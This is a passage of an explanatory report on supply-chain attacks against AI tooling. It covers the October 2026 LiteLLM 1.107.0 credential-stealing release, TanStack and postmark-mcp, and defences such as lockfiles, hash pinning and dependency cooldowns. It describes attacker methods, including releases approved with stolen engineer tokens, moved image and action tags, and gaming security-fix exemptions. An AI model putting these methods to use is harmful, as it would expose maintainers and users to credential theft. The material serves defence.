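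The attacker still had to get the release approved. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and a special account that works only from a physical device in the company's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release between them, because it wanted to allow more frequent releases and fixes to older versions. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release of version 1.107.0 and a second engineer's token to approve it.

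The relaxed rule made the attack easier, but the strict rule might not have stopped it. Wang points out that someone with an owner's token could have weakened or removed the rule. He believes the attacker used the engineers' tokens because two actions that looked normal would attract less attention in the audit log than another change to the security settings.

### Two hours of exposure on 21 October

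*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* gives exact times for the releases, in UTC:

| Where | Available from | Available until | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI, version 1.107.0 | 11:39 | 13:23 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Container images | 11:46 | 14:20 | 2 hours 34 minutes |

"Latest" and "main-stable" were among the tags that pointed to the malicious images, as *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, also reports. Users who chose "main-stable" out of caution therefore received the malicious version too. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, adds that the tags pointed to malicious images on both Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry.

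LiteLLM noticed the releases shortly before 13:00, about 80 minutes after the first upload. The images stayed up almost an hour longer than the PyPI package because it was early morning in California, and the company had to wake the people with access to the container registry.

Like the code in one of the March versions, the malicious code in 1.107.0 ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) found that it also started a background program that stole credentials again every hour and could download new code from the attacker. The malicious files were not in LiteLLM's public source code.

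Martin reported that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. He also wrote of tens of thousands of users, but as with postmark-mcp, the download count is not a count of users. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use such access to run AI services at the victim's expense. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

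LiteLLM responded as if the attacker had copied every credential it owned. It blocked further publishing, removed all members from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure was safe, and began to revoke every token for its internal systems and suppliers.

### Hardening the pipeline

At both TanStack and LiteLLM, the attacker got in through something that seemed unimportant, a size measurement or an experimental agent tool, and moved from there to the release process. Maintainers can make that move harder with ordinary security measures. *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026) treats stolen credentials as an insider threat, which suits these cases because an intruder with an engineer's token can do whatever that engineer can do.

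**Narrow token rights.** LiteLLM's agent platform needed to propose code, not to manage the whole organisation. If its token had been limited to a few repositories, the attacker could not have used it to switch off the releaser's protections. A token that can add a branch may still be able to start a workflow that reads the repository's secrets, so those secrets need their own restrictions on which jobs can use them.

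TanStack's release job could request a publishing token throughout its run, including during tests. A project can instead build and test in one job and publish in another, and give only the second job permission to request the token. TanStack's tests failed, so a separate publishing job that depended on them would not have started. Separating the jobs would not stop malware that lets the tests pass and alters the finished files before the publishing job receives them.

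A release job that starts with an empty cache, or uses one that only release jobs can write to, would not have loaded the files planted at TanStack. SLSA's stricter build level requires this separation by forbidding any build to insert false entries into a cache that another build uses. Releases are slower as a result, because the job has to download or rebuild more.

TanStack cleared its caches on the evening of the attack and restructured the size job. It also pinned outside components in its workflows to exact versions. According to SLSA, TanStack later removed the pull_request_target trigger and added a scanner that looks for dangerous workflow settings. Linsley acknowledged that the danger of this trigger was well known but that nobody had checked TanStack's workflows for it, a failure the scanner addresses.

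LiteLLM's master key still worked 136 days after the company published it by mistake. Overwriting the file did not remove copies that other people had already made. Companies should also close the accounts of people who leave because, as the CrowdSec case shows, a forgotten account can still give access to private repositories.

Requiring two engineers to approve a release doesn't stop an intruder who holds the tokens for both accounts. An approval that can come only from a physical device in the office is much harder to fake remotely. The approver also has to see where the code comes from. LiteLLM's altered releaser fetched code from a different repository, so someone who checked only the version number could have approved the malicious release in good faith.

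The approval must also come before the build job can obtain its publishing token. Linsley noted that once a project has set up trusted publishing, any code that runs in the approved workflow can request a token and publish, with no review of individual releases. An approval placed only before TanStack's publishing step would not have stopped the malware, which never used that step.

Anyone with an owner's token can undo all of these settings, so owner accounts need the strongest protection, and automated tools should never use their tokens. Alerts can help when that protection fails. The LiteLLM attacker had to switch off the releaser's restrictions, an unusual change that could have triggered a warning before the release went out. SLSA suggests that an alert for packages published during failed jobs would have detected the TanStack attack within minutes. That alert would miss an attacker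 whose code lets the job finish normally.

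## Lockfiles and hash checks

People who install a connector cannot repair its publisher's build pipeline, but they can use a lockfile to avoid automatically running the latest release. A lockfile records the exact version of each direct and transitive dependency, and usually a hash of each downloaded file. Later installations follow that record, so a trojanised release published after the lockfile was created will not be installed until someone updates the lockfile.

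### The entry and the check

A JavaScript project usually has two files that describe its dependencies. Developers list the direct dependencies in package.json, often as version ranges. npm then works out a complete set of packages that fits all the ranges and writes it to package-lock.json. According to npm's documentation page *package-lock.json*, entries in this file include the package's version, the address it came from and a SHA-512 or SHA-1 hash of the file. Entries also mark packages that have an install script, so a reader can see when an update introduces one.

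On a later installation, npm downloads the file, computes its hash and compares it with the recorded one. If the two differ, npm rejects the file and stops. The check works even if an attacker controls the server or the network connection.

A hash check relies on second-preimage resistance, which means that, given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. For SHA-256, an attacker without a shortcut would have to try about 2^256 files, far more than any computer could.

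A dishonest publisher has an easier task because he can choose both files. He could prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash, wait for users to lock the harmless one, then serve the other. To prevent this, the hash function must also be collision resistant, meaning that nobody can find any two files with the same hash. SHA-1 lost this property in practice in 2017, when researchers produced such a pair, but SHA-256 and SHA-512 still have it.

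The project also has to have saved the hash before the download, so that someone who intercepts the connection cannot change it. The registry sends a hash with each package, but according to an old post on npm's blog, an interceptor can change both the file and that hash.

### One connector, three launch settings

Suppose the mail connector is at version 1.4.2 and needs a networking library at version 2.3.0 or later, but below 3.0.0. When the user sets up the connector on Monday, the library's newest version is 2.3.0. On Tuesday an attacker attacks in one of three ways. On Wednesday the user starts the connector on a new laptop with an empty cache.

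| Launch setting | Attacker publishes connector 1.4.3 | Attacker publishes library 2.3.1 | Attacker replaces the file for connector 1.4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version | Malicious connector | Clean connector, malicious library | Malicious connector |
| Exact version 1.4.2 | Clean connector and library | Clean connector, malicious library | Malicious connector |
| Lockfile with hashes | Clean connector and library | Clean connector and library | Installation stops with an error |

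The attack in the last column is rare on npm and PyPI, which do not let publishers replace a released file. It is more plausible on a company's own mirror, where files may be easier to replace.

FutureSearch was attacked through the library in March 2026. According to its timeline, Cursor started the company's connector with uvx, which fetched the malicious LiteLLM 1.82.8 at 10:58 UTC, six minutes after its upload. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* attributes the compromise to "an unpinned dependency auto downloaded by uvx". Naming an exact version of the connector would have helped only if that version also required an exact version of LiteLLM.

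Adding a version number to the launch command does not give a user the protection described in the last row. npm's documentation for npx describes no way to lock the dependencies of a package it fetches, and uvx runs each tool separately from any project and its lockfile. The user can instead create a small project with the connector as its only direct dependency, install it from a lockfile, and have the AI application start the installed copy. This takes a few minutes and some familiarity with the tools, so people who paste a connector's launch command from a guide are unlikely to do it.

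A cutoff date is a simpler, partial substitute for a lockfile. Simon Willison, a software developer, sets one in his build jobs so that uvx picks the newest version available on that date. He does this to avoid repeated downloads, but it also keeps out anything published later, including transitive dependencies. It records no hashes, so it would not detect a replaced file.

### Strict installation in npm, pip and uv

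A lockfile protects a project only if the installer follows it. The ordinary npm install command uses the lockfile but changes it to match package.json if the two disagree. The stricter npm ci command stops with an error instead. According to npm, it requires an existing lockfile, deletes any packages already installed in the project and never writes to package.json or the lockfile. It suits build machines, where nobody is watching for unexpected changes.

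npm 12 also restricts where packages may come from. By default, it refuses dependencies from Git repositories and from web addresses outside the configured registry. GitHub explained that a Git dependency could otherwise run code during installation even if the user had turned off install scripts.

pip, Python's standard installer, has an option called --require-hashes. With this option, pip installs nothing unless the project's requirements file gives an exact version and at least one hash for every package, including transitive dependencies. The rule has to cover everything, because an attacker needs only one unlisted package. Developers usually generate the file with another tool, since collecting the hashes by hand would be tedious.

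uv, the Python package manager that includes uvx, writes a lockfile with hashes for each project. It normally updates this file when the project's requirements change. With the --locked option, it stops if the lockfile is out of date. The --frozen option makes uv install from the lockfile without checking whether it still matches the requirements. Both prevent a silent change, but --locked also reveals that someone forgot to update the file.

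For years, each Python tool had its own lockfile format. In March 2025, Python's developers accepted PEP 751, a proposal that defines a common format called pylock.toml. The format requires hashes for downloadable package files and lets an installer install packages without working out which versions to use. That year, pip added an experimental command for writing pylock.toml files. uv can export to the format and install from it, but keeps its own format for everyday use because pylock.toml cannot express everything uv records.

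### Why a tag is not a pin

Names like "main-stable" for a container image or "v5" for a pipeline component are movable tags, though they may look fixed. Attackers redirected tags like these in the Trivy attack of March 2026.

The attackers repeated the method on 24 June with codfish/semantic-release-action, which many projects use to publish releases from GitHub's build jobs. Schneider (2026) reports in *Dependency cooldowns* that the attackers moved 23 tags to a single malicious commit. A project that named any major version from v1 to v5 would run the malicious code in its next job, without a new version number to notice or an update to approve.

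Pinning by hash prevents this. Git identifies each commit by a hash that depends on its source files and their history, so an attacker can move a tag but cannot change what the commit's hash refers to. A container image's digest is the SHA-256 hash of a list containing the hash of each layer, so it fixes every file in the image, including the connector's transitive dependencies. When attackers moved LiteLLM's "latest" and "main-stable" tags in October 2026, anyone who had specified an earlier image by its digest would have kept that image.

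A hash pin covers only the item it is applied to. A pinned pipeline component can still download a tool under a movable tag each time it runs, so that tool needs its own pin.

Update bots can also undo the protection. Schneider warns that a bot updates a pin by looking up the commit that the tag currently points to. If an attacker has just moved the tag, the bot proposes the malicious commit in a change that looks like any other update. He recommends checking that a pinned commit belongs to a tag or branch of the original project. After an attack like the one on codfish, however, the malicious commit belongs to a tag, so only checking the project's branches could reveal it.

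### Lockfiles in seven package managers

In *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*, Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) examined how seven package managers create and use lockfiles. The seven did not include pip or uv. The researchers read the tools' source code and documentation, looked for lockfiles in 4,859 active GitHub projects, and interviewed 15 developers.

| Package manager | Records hashes | Stops by default if the lockfile and dependency list disagree | Projects with a lockfile in the repository |
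|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | Yes | No | 53% |
| pnpm (JavaScript) | Yes | No | 36% |
| Cargo (Rust) | Yes | No | 70.9% |
| Poetry (Python) | Yes | Yes | 83.8% |
| Pipenv (Python) | Yes | No | 86.2% |
| Gradle (Java) | No | Yes | 0.9% |
| Go | Yes | Yes | 99.7% |

The npm and pnpm figures are shares of the same 1,916 JavaScript projects, so about 89% of those projects had an npm or pnpm lockfile. The Pipenv figure comes from only 29 projects.

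Defaults seem to matter a great deal. Gradle was the only tool that required developers to ask for a lockfile, and only three of its 323 projects had one. Go creates its file automatically and keeps the hashes in a separate file, which leaves the list of packages short enough to read. A Go developer told the researchers that his list rarely filled more than one screen.

All five JavaScript developers, by contrast, found their lockfiles too long and hard to read. One said that Git sometimes had trouble displaying the changes. No interviewee examined the recorded hashes during review. They trusted the package manager to check them, which is reasonable because a person cannot tell a good hash from a bad one by looking at it. Most of those who kept lockfiles looked instead at package names, addresses, versions and the number of transitive dependencies.

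Six of the 15 developers did not keep a lockfile in their repository. Four of the six said this was because they wrote libraries. A library's lockfile fixes the versions its own developers install, but its users get whatever versions their installer selects. One developer worried that a lockfile would give him a "false sense of security" because his tests would run against versions that his users might not have. Gamage and colleagues suggest that such projects keep a lockfile and run their tests both with and without it.

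A connector's source repository may contain a complete lockfile, but a user who runs the published package with npx does not benefit from it.

### Pinning only direct dependencies

Some projects pin their direct dependencies by replacing the version ranges in package.json with exact versions, but let npm choose the versions of transitive dependencies. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, tested whether this reduces exposure to malicious updates. They made a second package.json, with every direct dependency pinned, for each of 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories that use npm.

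They then worked out what both versions of each project would have installed at five points between September 2022 and September 2023, using an npm option that selects packages as if it were an earlier date. At each point they counted the floating dependencies, which are links between packages that accept a range of versions and so could let in a malicious release.

Pinning had little effect overall. The average number of floating links fell from 432 to 428, and the median from 65 to 60. Most links belong to transitive dependencies, whose version ranges other people choose. The typical GitHub repository in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, not counting tools used only in development.

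The effect also depended on a project's size. The researchers fitted a statistical model that compares the pinned and unpinned versions of the same project. If n is the total number of packages, the model estimates the effect of pinning on the logarithm of one plus the number of floating links as

−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n).

Pinning reduces the number of floating links by about 28% in a project with 10 packages and by about 12% in one with 100, but increases it by about 13% in one with 2,000. The effect changes direction at 498 packages, a size that 26% of the GitHub repositories reached.

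The increase comes from the way npm handles duplicates. Suppose a project and one of its dependencies both use a date library. The project accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to 2.0.0, and the dependency needs at least 1.4.0. npm can satisfy both with one copy of version 1.5.0. If the project pins version 1.2.0, npm has to install that version as well as 1.5.0. The older copy brings its own dependencies, which have floating ranges and may include a package that the newer version no longer uses. In a large project, such additions can outnumber the links that pinning removed.

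Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so pinning causes conflicts instead of extra copies. The result therefore does not apply directly to Python connectors.

The study's design may also exaggerate the harm. He and colleagues pinned each dependency to the lowest version its range allowed and assumed that nobody updated it for a year. A team that pins current versions and updates them regularly should have fewer duplicates. The study also counted opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks, and treated every package as an equally likely target.

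The simulation did not test lockfiles, although the paper's title seems to dismiss them. A full lockfile also fixes the versions of transitive dependencies, so an installation that follows it leaves no version open to change. The researchers recommend a lockfile for applications, and found that 44% of the GitHub repositories in their sample had committed npm's lockfile. Their warning applies much more closely to a connector launched through npx with an exact version number, because npx still chooses the versions of the connector's dependencies when it installs the package on a new machine.

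### Pinning on behalf of other users

The same researchers also asked whether a few careful maintainers could protect everyone else. They mapped 1.57 million npm packages and 7.87 million dependency links, then simulated attacks on the 1,000 packages through which an attacker could reach the most downloads. Without defences, an attack affected an average of 1.93% of all npm downloads.

In the simulation, the maintainers of selected packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update. The researchers compared pinning only the direct dependencies with "transitive pinning", in which a package passes its complete set of locked dependencies to its users. The best choice of packages reduced the average impact as follows:

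| Packages defended | Direct dependencies pinned | All dependencies pinned and passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 51% |
| 100 | 30% | 76% |

These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the maintainers review each update immediately and recognise every malicious one. Even so, the gap between the two methods suggests that a lockfile would protect many more people if package authors could publish it with their packages and npm installed the versions it lists.

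npm has moved in the opposite direction. It used to support a publishable lockfile, npm-shrinkwrap.json. An older version of npm's documentation advised against publishing one except for command-line tools and similar finished programs, a description that fits many local connectors. Version 12, released on 8 July 2026, removed the feature, according to the release notes in npm's *12.0.0* (2026). npm now ignores such a file if it finds one inside a dependency.

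npm tells publishers to bundle their dependencies instead, which means packing copies of them into the package itself. A user who names an exact version of a fully bundled connector therefore also gets a fixed set of dependencies. The drawback is that if one of the bundled libraries has a security flaw, the user has to wait for the connector's publisher to release a new version.

### How a locked project still takes a bad release

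A lockfile preserves whatever versions were current when someone created it. If a developer had created one at 11:00 UTC on 24 March 2026 with the newest LiteLLM, it would have recorded version 1.82.8 and the hash of the malicious file. Every colleague and build machine using that lockfile would then have installed the same file, and the hash check would have succeeded. Once PyPI blocked the download, new installations would have failed, but a machine with a cached copy could have continued to use it.

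Installers can compare a lockfile with lists of known malware. *This week in package management* (2026) reported in May that uv's audit command had begun to block locked installations that match one of these lists. This check works only after someone has identified the malicious release, so it doesn't help in the first hours after publication.

Malicious releases more commonly get in through routine updates. When a developer or bot refreshes a lockfile, the package manager may select new versions of dozens of packages, including any malicious release available at that moment. Developers sometimes do this without meaning to update anything. One developer whom Gamage and colleagues interviewed said that when an installation fails, people mostly delete the installed packages and the lockfile and try again. npm then chooses every version afresh.

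Review could catch a bad entry, but few people read lockfile changes closely. One Python developer said he did not get much value from reviewing them, and another said he was much more likely to read changes to the short list of direct dependencies.

An attacker can propose an apparently harmless change to a project that also adds an altered package and its correct hash to the lockfile, so the installer's check succeeds. Two Rust developers guarded against this by repeating a contributor's update on their own machines and comparing the resulting lockfiles. npm 12 makes the attack harder by refusing packages from unfamiliar web addresses, but an attacker can still choose a malicious package on the registry itself.

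A lockfile is useful after an attack even if nobody has read it, because its history in the repository shows which versions the project specified and when. After the March attack, LiteLLM published hashes for 20 PyPI releases and 20 container images that it had checked. A team with recorded hashes could compare them with this list without reconstructing what its machines had downloaded.

### The cost of staying on old versions

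A project that never updates its lockfile avoids new malicious releases, but it also misses fixes for accidental security flaws. In a simulation by He and colleagues, projects with pinned direct dependencies had an average of 2.70 packages with known flaws, compared with 2.13 for the original projects. The average number of outdated direct dependencies rose from 5.96 to 8.78. A neglected full lockfile could leave even more flaws unfixed, because it also blocks fixes to transitive dependencies.

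Malicious code can do harm as soon as it runs, whereas many known flaws are hard to exploit in practice or lie in code that the program never uses. But a malicious release usually disappears within hours or days, while a flaw in a locked version remains until someone updates the package, and attackers can use the flaw's public description to find it. A mail connector is especially exposed to flaws in the libraries it uses to read messages, because anyone can send it a message.

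Developers disagree about how to balance the two risks. One JavaScript developer in the interviews preferred to install the newest compatible versions every time rather than rely on a lockfile that might be six months old. A Python developer updated his lockfile only when he had time to deal with the problems new versions might cause.

Tools such as Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, read the lockfile and warn about known flaws, even in transitive dependencies, so a team can install an urgent fix while its other updates wait out a cooldown. He et al. caution that npm's lockfile was not designed for such selective updates, so each team must decide for itself which of several hundred packages to change and when.

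## Waiting some days before taking an update

A lockfile fixes versions until someone updates it, and the update can then bring in whatever the registry offers at that moment. A cooldown excludes any release younger than a set age. If the mail connector's networking library publishes version 2.3.1 this morning and the user has set a three-day cooldown, the installer ignores 2.3.1 and installs 2.3.0. The delay is meant to give someone time to notice a malicious release and the registry time to remove it.

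### Waiting time against time to removal

Let c be the waiting time and d the time from a malicious release's publication to its removal. An installer that waits this long can pick up the release only while the release's age is between c and d. Waiting therefore shortens the period of exposure from d to d − c, or eliminates it if c is longer than d.

The price is that an urgent security fix also arrives c late, unless the user or the tool exempts it.

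| Malicious release | Time available (d) | 1-day wait | 3-day wait | 7-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Spared | Spared | Spared |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Spared | Spared | Spared |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Several hours | Spared | Spared | Spared |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | About 8 days at most | Exposed for up to 7 days | Exposed for up to 5 days | Exposed for up to 1 day |

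The TanStack interval is the least exact, but the result is the same for any removal within 24 hours. The October LiteLLM row covers only the Python package, because a cooldown in a Python installer does not affect a server that fetches a container image by the tag "latest".

A seven-day wait would have only partly protected users of postmark-mcp. The package first appeared on 15 September, so a user with this rule could not have installed any version before 22 September. For about the next two days, the installer would have offered only harmless versions. The first malicious version became old enough to install on 24 September, and the package was gone by the 25th. A slightly longer wait would have protected the user completely, but only because Koi found the malicious code when it did.

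### What the counts of past attacks show

William Woodruff made the best-known case for cooldowns in a November 2025 essay, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. Eight of the ten supply chain attacks he examined had a window of less than a week. He concluded that a 7-day wait would have kept most of the attacks from users, and a 14-day wait all but one. The exception must be the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on many Linux systems, which went undiscovered for five weeks. The critic insanitybit (2025) went through the same examples in *on dependency cooldowns*.

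GitHub reached a similar view when it gave Dependabot a default three-day wait. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* draws on a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. Registries or publishers removed several of the malicious releases within hours, including those of axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. GitHub concluded that a cooldown could have filtered out most of these short-lived releases, but it does not say how many of the 21 incidents a three-day wait would have stopped.

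Both lists contain only attacks that someone found, so malicious releases that nobody has noticed cannot lower the success rate. Widely reported attacks may also be unusually easy to find, since more people watch popular packages. A small connector with a few hundred users could carry hidden code for much longer.

GitHub also cites more than 6,500 advisories about npm malware in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. That figure is weak evidence of how often trusted packages receive malicious updates. According to PyPI, most malware on its own registry comes in new packages, often with names that imitate real ones.

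insanitybit's main criticism is that the counts describe attackers who expected their victims to update quickly. If most users waited a week, attackers would have a reason to change their methods, and past windows would no longer predict future ones. This does not make a cooldown useless today, and insanitybit agrees that a delay would have helped in at least one of the ten cases. It does mean that "8 out of 10" is a description of 2025 and earlier, not a lasting rate of protection.

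### Which tools wait by default

Renovate, another update bot, introduced one of the first cooldowns in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a new release within 72 hours, and a withdrawal could break projects that had already adopted the release. Security became the main reason for cooldowns only in 2025, and most of the large package managers for JavaScript and Python added them within a few months of each other.

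The table combines the version history compiled by Nesbitt with the tools' own announcements.

| Tool | Cooldown available since | Wait if the user sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| npm | February 2026 | None |
| pnpm | September 2025 | 1 day, since April 2026 |
| Yarn | September 2025 | 1 day for new projects, since May 2026 |
| uv | December 2025 (a fixed cutoff date earlier) | None |
| pip | April 2026 (a fixed cutoff date from January) | None |
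| Dependabot | July 2025 | 3 days, since July 2026 |

A fixed cutoff date gives the same result every time, but the user has to keep moving it forward to receive updates. A rolling wait, such as "three days", moves forward by itself. Ruby's Bundler added one in June 2026. As of August, developers of the package tools for Go and PHP were still discussing the idea, and Nesbitt found no such discussion for Java's Maven and Gradle. Snyk's bot has the longest wait on Nesbitt's list, 21 days for automatic upgrades, and users cannot change it.

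Robert noted that npm's cooldown was still off by default when version 12 came out in July 2026. The lack of a default cooldown in npm matters most for connectors, because so many of their launch commands use npx.

pnpm's default is also weaker than it looks. Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, announced that pnpm would not select releases less than a day old. But the release notes in *npm pnpm 11.1.3* describe a "loose mode", which applies unless the user chooses otherwise. If pnpm ends up selecting a version that is too new, it adds that version to the project's list of exemptions and continues. A user who wants a firm rule has to turn on the strict setting.

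### Setting a cooldown for a connector

A cooldown in a project's settings covers only that project. An AI application usually starts a connector outside any project, so the cooldown has to apply to the whole machine. PyPI recommends this for the same reason and gives the example of a three-day wait set in the user's general settings for uv or pip. If FutureSearch's machine had used such a cooldown in March 2026, uvx would have skipped a LiteLLM release that was six minutes old.

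pipx, a tool that installs and runs Python programs, accepts a cooldown both when it installs a program and when it runs one on demand. pipx's *Dependency cooldown* suggests setting the rule once in the user's shell profile, a file of commands that runs when a terminal opens. An AI application launched from a desktop icon may never read that file, so the user should check that the setting reaches the connector.

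An update bot's cooldown has a narrower effect than an installer's. Dependabot delays its own proposals, but a developer who updates a package by hand bypasses that delay. The two cooldowns can also conflict. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes an automated build that stopped in July 2026 because a version of caniuse-lite, a transitive dependency updated almost daily, was less than four and a half hours old. pnpm was applying the rule as configured, but failures like this tempt teams to switch it off.

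Companies that publish packages for their own staff have a similar problem. The new one-day defaults also block these packages for 24 hours after upload, according to *ARTIFACTORY* (Mansharof, 2026), a support article for a product that hosts private registries. The article explains how to disable the rule. A narrower fix is to exempt only the company's own packages and keep the wait for all others.

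A waiting period can fail if it is counted from the wrong date. npm and PyPI record when a file was uploaded, and publishers cannot backdate that record. But for components of GitHub's build jobs, Nesbitt found that Dependabot uses the date of the commit behind a tag. A commit made 100 days ago passes a seven-day check even if the release came out yesterday. Git also lets committers choose a commit's date, so an attacker could move a tag to a malicious commit that appears to be months old.

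### Letting urgent fixes through

Willison supports cooldowns but names delayed security fixes as the one counter-argument. The tools deal with this in different ways.

GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) states that Dependabot delays routine updates but still opens security updates immediately. For security updates, Dependabot also overrides the cooldowns in pnpm and Yarn, which could otherwise block the fix. pnpm's command for repairing known flaws adds the repaired versions to its list of cooldown exemptions. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait automatically if the version in the lockfile has a published security advisory.

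With pip, users have to override the wait by hand, so they have to hear about the flaw first. PyPI therefore advises combining a cooldown with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. None of these exemptions helps if a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it as a security problem, because the fix is then delayed like any other release.

Attackers could also exploit an exemption. insanitybit suggests that an attacker who controls a package could report a flaw in an earlier version, so that the malicious release goes out as the urgent fix. The attacker would have to get the report into the database that the update tool checks, which is harder than uploading a package. But in March 2026 TeamPCP controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive, and a security notice from that account would have looked credible. A person should therefore read an exempted update before merging it,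 even when it is urgent.

### Early adoption among popular projects

In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) measured how many projects turned on cooldown while it was still optional. They started with the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, stars being a rough measure of popularity, and kept the 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. They read every change to those configurations between July 2025 and April 2026.

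Only 135 repositories, or 9.2%, adopted a cooldown in those ten months. Adoption grew fastest in March and April 2026. The attack on axios on 31 March may have prompted some of the later adoptions, but the study could not separate its effect from the general trend. No repository removed the cooldown permanently. Three Homebrew repositories removed it while their maintainers investigated why Dependabot had stopped opening proposals, but all three later restored it.

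The researchers also searched commit messages and discussions for each project's reason. They found a reason in 92 cases, 83 of which involved security. In 43 cases the maintainers were responding to a warning from a tool that checks configuration files, such as zizmor. Many projects therefore added a cooldown because a tool flagged that it was missing, not because they had worked out how long to wait.

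This may explain why 64.3% of the configurations with a general waiting period used seven days. According to Nesbitt, seven days is also the minimum that zizmor accepts by default. Very few projects set different waits for large and small updates, and only 2% of configurations listed packages that should skip the wait. Tanaka and colleagues caution that the popularity of seven days does not make it the best choice.

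Adopters tended to be larger projects with more to update. They had a median of 360 contributors, compared with 179 for the others, and received 54 Dependabot proposals during the study, compared with 19. The study sampled highly visible projects, so the adoption rate among small connectors could be quite different. The study also ended before GitHub introduced the three-day default, which has applied since July to every project that uses Dependabot on github.com and has not chosen its own setting.

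### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that the method depends on other people being attacked first. Users without a cooldown install the new release, suffer the theft and raise the alarm, and those who waited benefit. He argues that even if this works for individuals, it cannot last as a sensible or moral system for everyone.

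Woodruff answers that security companies examine new releases during the wait, so nobody has to be a victim. The incidents only partly support this.

The March attack on LiteLLM counts against relying on scanners to find malware during the wait. FutureSearch, whose machine the malware had crashed, reported it to PyPI before any scanning company did. But this does not show that a scanner would have failed. If users wait three days, a scanner has that long to find the malware and does not have to beat the first victim. A scanner that installed version 1.82.8 on a test machine should also have set off the same runaway processes that FutureSearch saw.

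Security specialists did better in other cases. Reports from PyPI's trusted reporters triggered the automatic quarantine of telnyx. Outside researchers, including one at StepSecurity, raised the alarm at TanStack, while LiteLLM credits another security company, Aikido, with discovering the wider campaign. No account of the TanStack discovery depends on a user first noticing stolen credentials. Koi's monitoring product flagged postmark-mcp, but only after the malicious version had been available for days.

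It is unclear whether the October attack on LiteLLM supports Paterson. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared 18 minutes after PyPI had removed the release, but a scanner may have flagged the release before that report was published. The XZ Utils backdoor supports Paterson more clearly, because it was found when a system ran more slowly than expected, which someone could notice only by using the software.

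Scanners can therefore replace some early users, but not all. How reliably they recognise malicious code is a separate problem. For now there will still be early users, because npm, pip and uv install new releases immediately by default. Paterson's complaint about fairness remains, since the people left exposed are mostly those who have never heard of the delay setting.

He would move the wait to the registry. Publishers would upload releases as they do now, but the registry would hold each one for some days before anyone could install it. Scanners and volunteer testers could examine it during that time, and every user would have the same protection without configuring anything. Debian, a Linux distribution, already holds new packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" version. On a much smaller scale, the Ruby package server gem.coop offers a test service that holds back new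 releases for 48 hours.

With a queue, the registry could also notify all of a package's maintainers that a new release was waiting, which a cooldown on the user's machine cannot do. At LiteLLM in March and at TanStack in May, the real maintainers would have learned of the unauthorised releases before any user could install them. The notice would not have helped with postmark-mcp, because its publisher was the attacker. A registry would also need staff to let urgent fixes through, and Paterson suggests charging companies for faster review to help pay for this.

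Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* argues for a gradual release, in which a new version reaches a growing share of users. Some users would still receive a malicious version first, but they could be chosen at random.

### Malicious code that outlasts the wait

An attacker who expects a seven-day cooldown can write code that does nothing for its first ten days. Anyone watching for stolen data or strange network traffic would see nothing until the users who waited had installed the release too. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

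In the earlier rule, a delayed trigger makes d longer. If the code stays inactive for ten days and people need another day to recognise the attack, only a cooldown of more than eleven days protects the user. The delay also gives others more time to detect the attack. The malicious file is public for those ten days, so anyone can compare it with the previous version, and the real maintainer may notice a release that nobody on the project made. Attackers who steal credentials therefore have good reason to act quickly, though a dishonest publisher who owns the package can wait.

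GitHub's third exception needs a qualification. Attackers controlled the build process at TanStack and at LiteLLM in October, but a one-day wait would have protected users of both packages. However a malicious release was made, waiting works if other people discover the compromise before the wait ends.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that waiting does not create trust. Sonatype sells a competing product that blocks suspicious releases, but the point holds for any package that few people examine. The rule measures only how long a release has been public. If a connector has only a handful of users, nobody may have read a new release's code after seven days, yet the installer will treat it the same as a release that a hundred researchers have checked.

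## Reviewing updates to connectors with wide permissions

A team that cannot rely on others to examine a connector's releases must review them itself, but no team can examine every update closely. Ferreira, Jia and colleagues (2021) counted 5,042 updates in one year to the dependencies of 100 widely used npm packages in *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System*. Reviewers therefore have to focus on the updates that could do the most harm.

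### Choosing which updates to read

A workable rule for reviewing updates starts with what the connector can actually read, send, delete or spend, whatever its purpose. A weather connector that runs outside a sandbox has the rights of the user's account, so it can open the same files as a file connector. Moving it into a sandbox without file access saves review work on every later update.

The reviewer then checks whether the update widens that access, for example by requesting another key, a new folder or the right to delete messages as well as send them.

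| What the connector can do | Routine update | Update that widens access |
|---|---|---|
| Read public information, inside a sandbox | Automated comparison | A person reads the changes |
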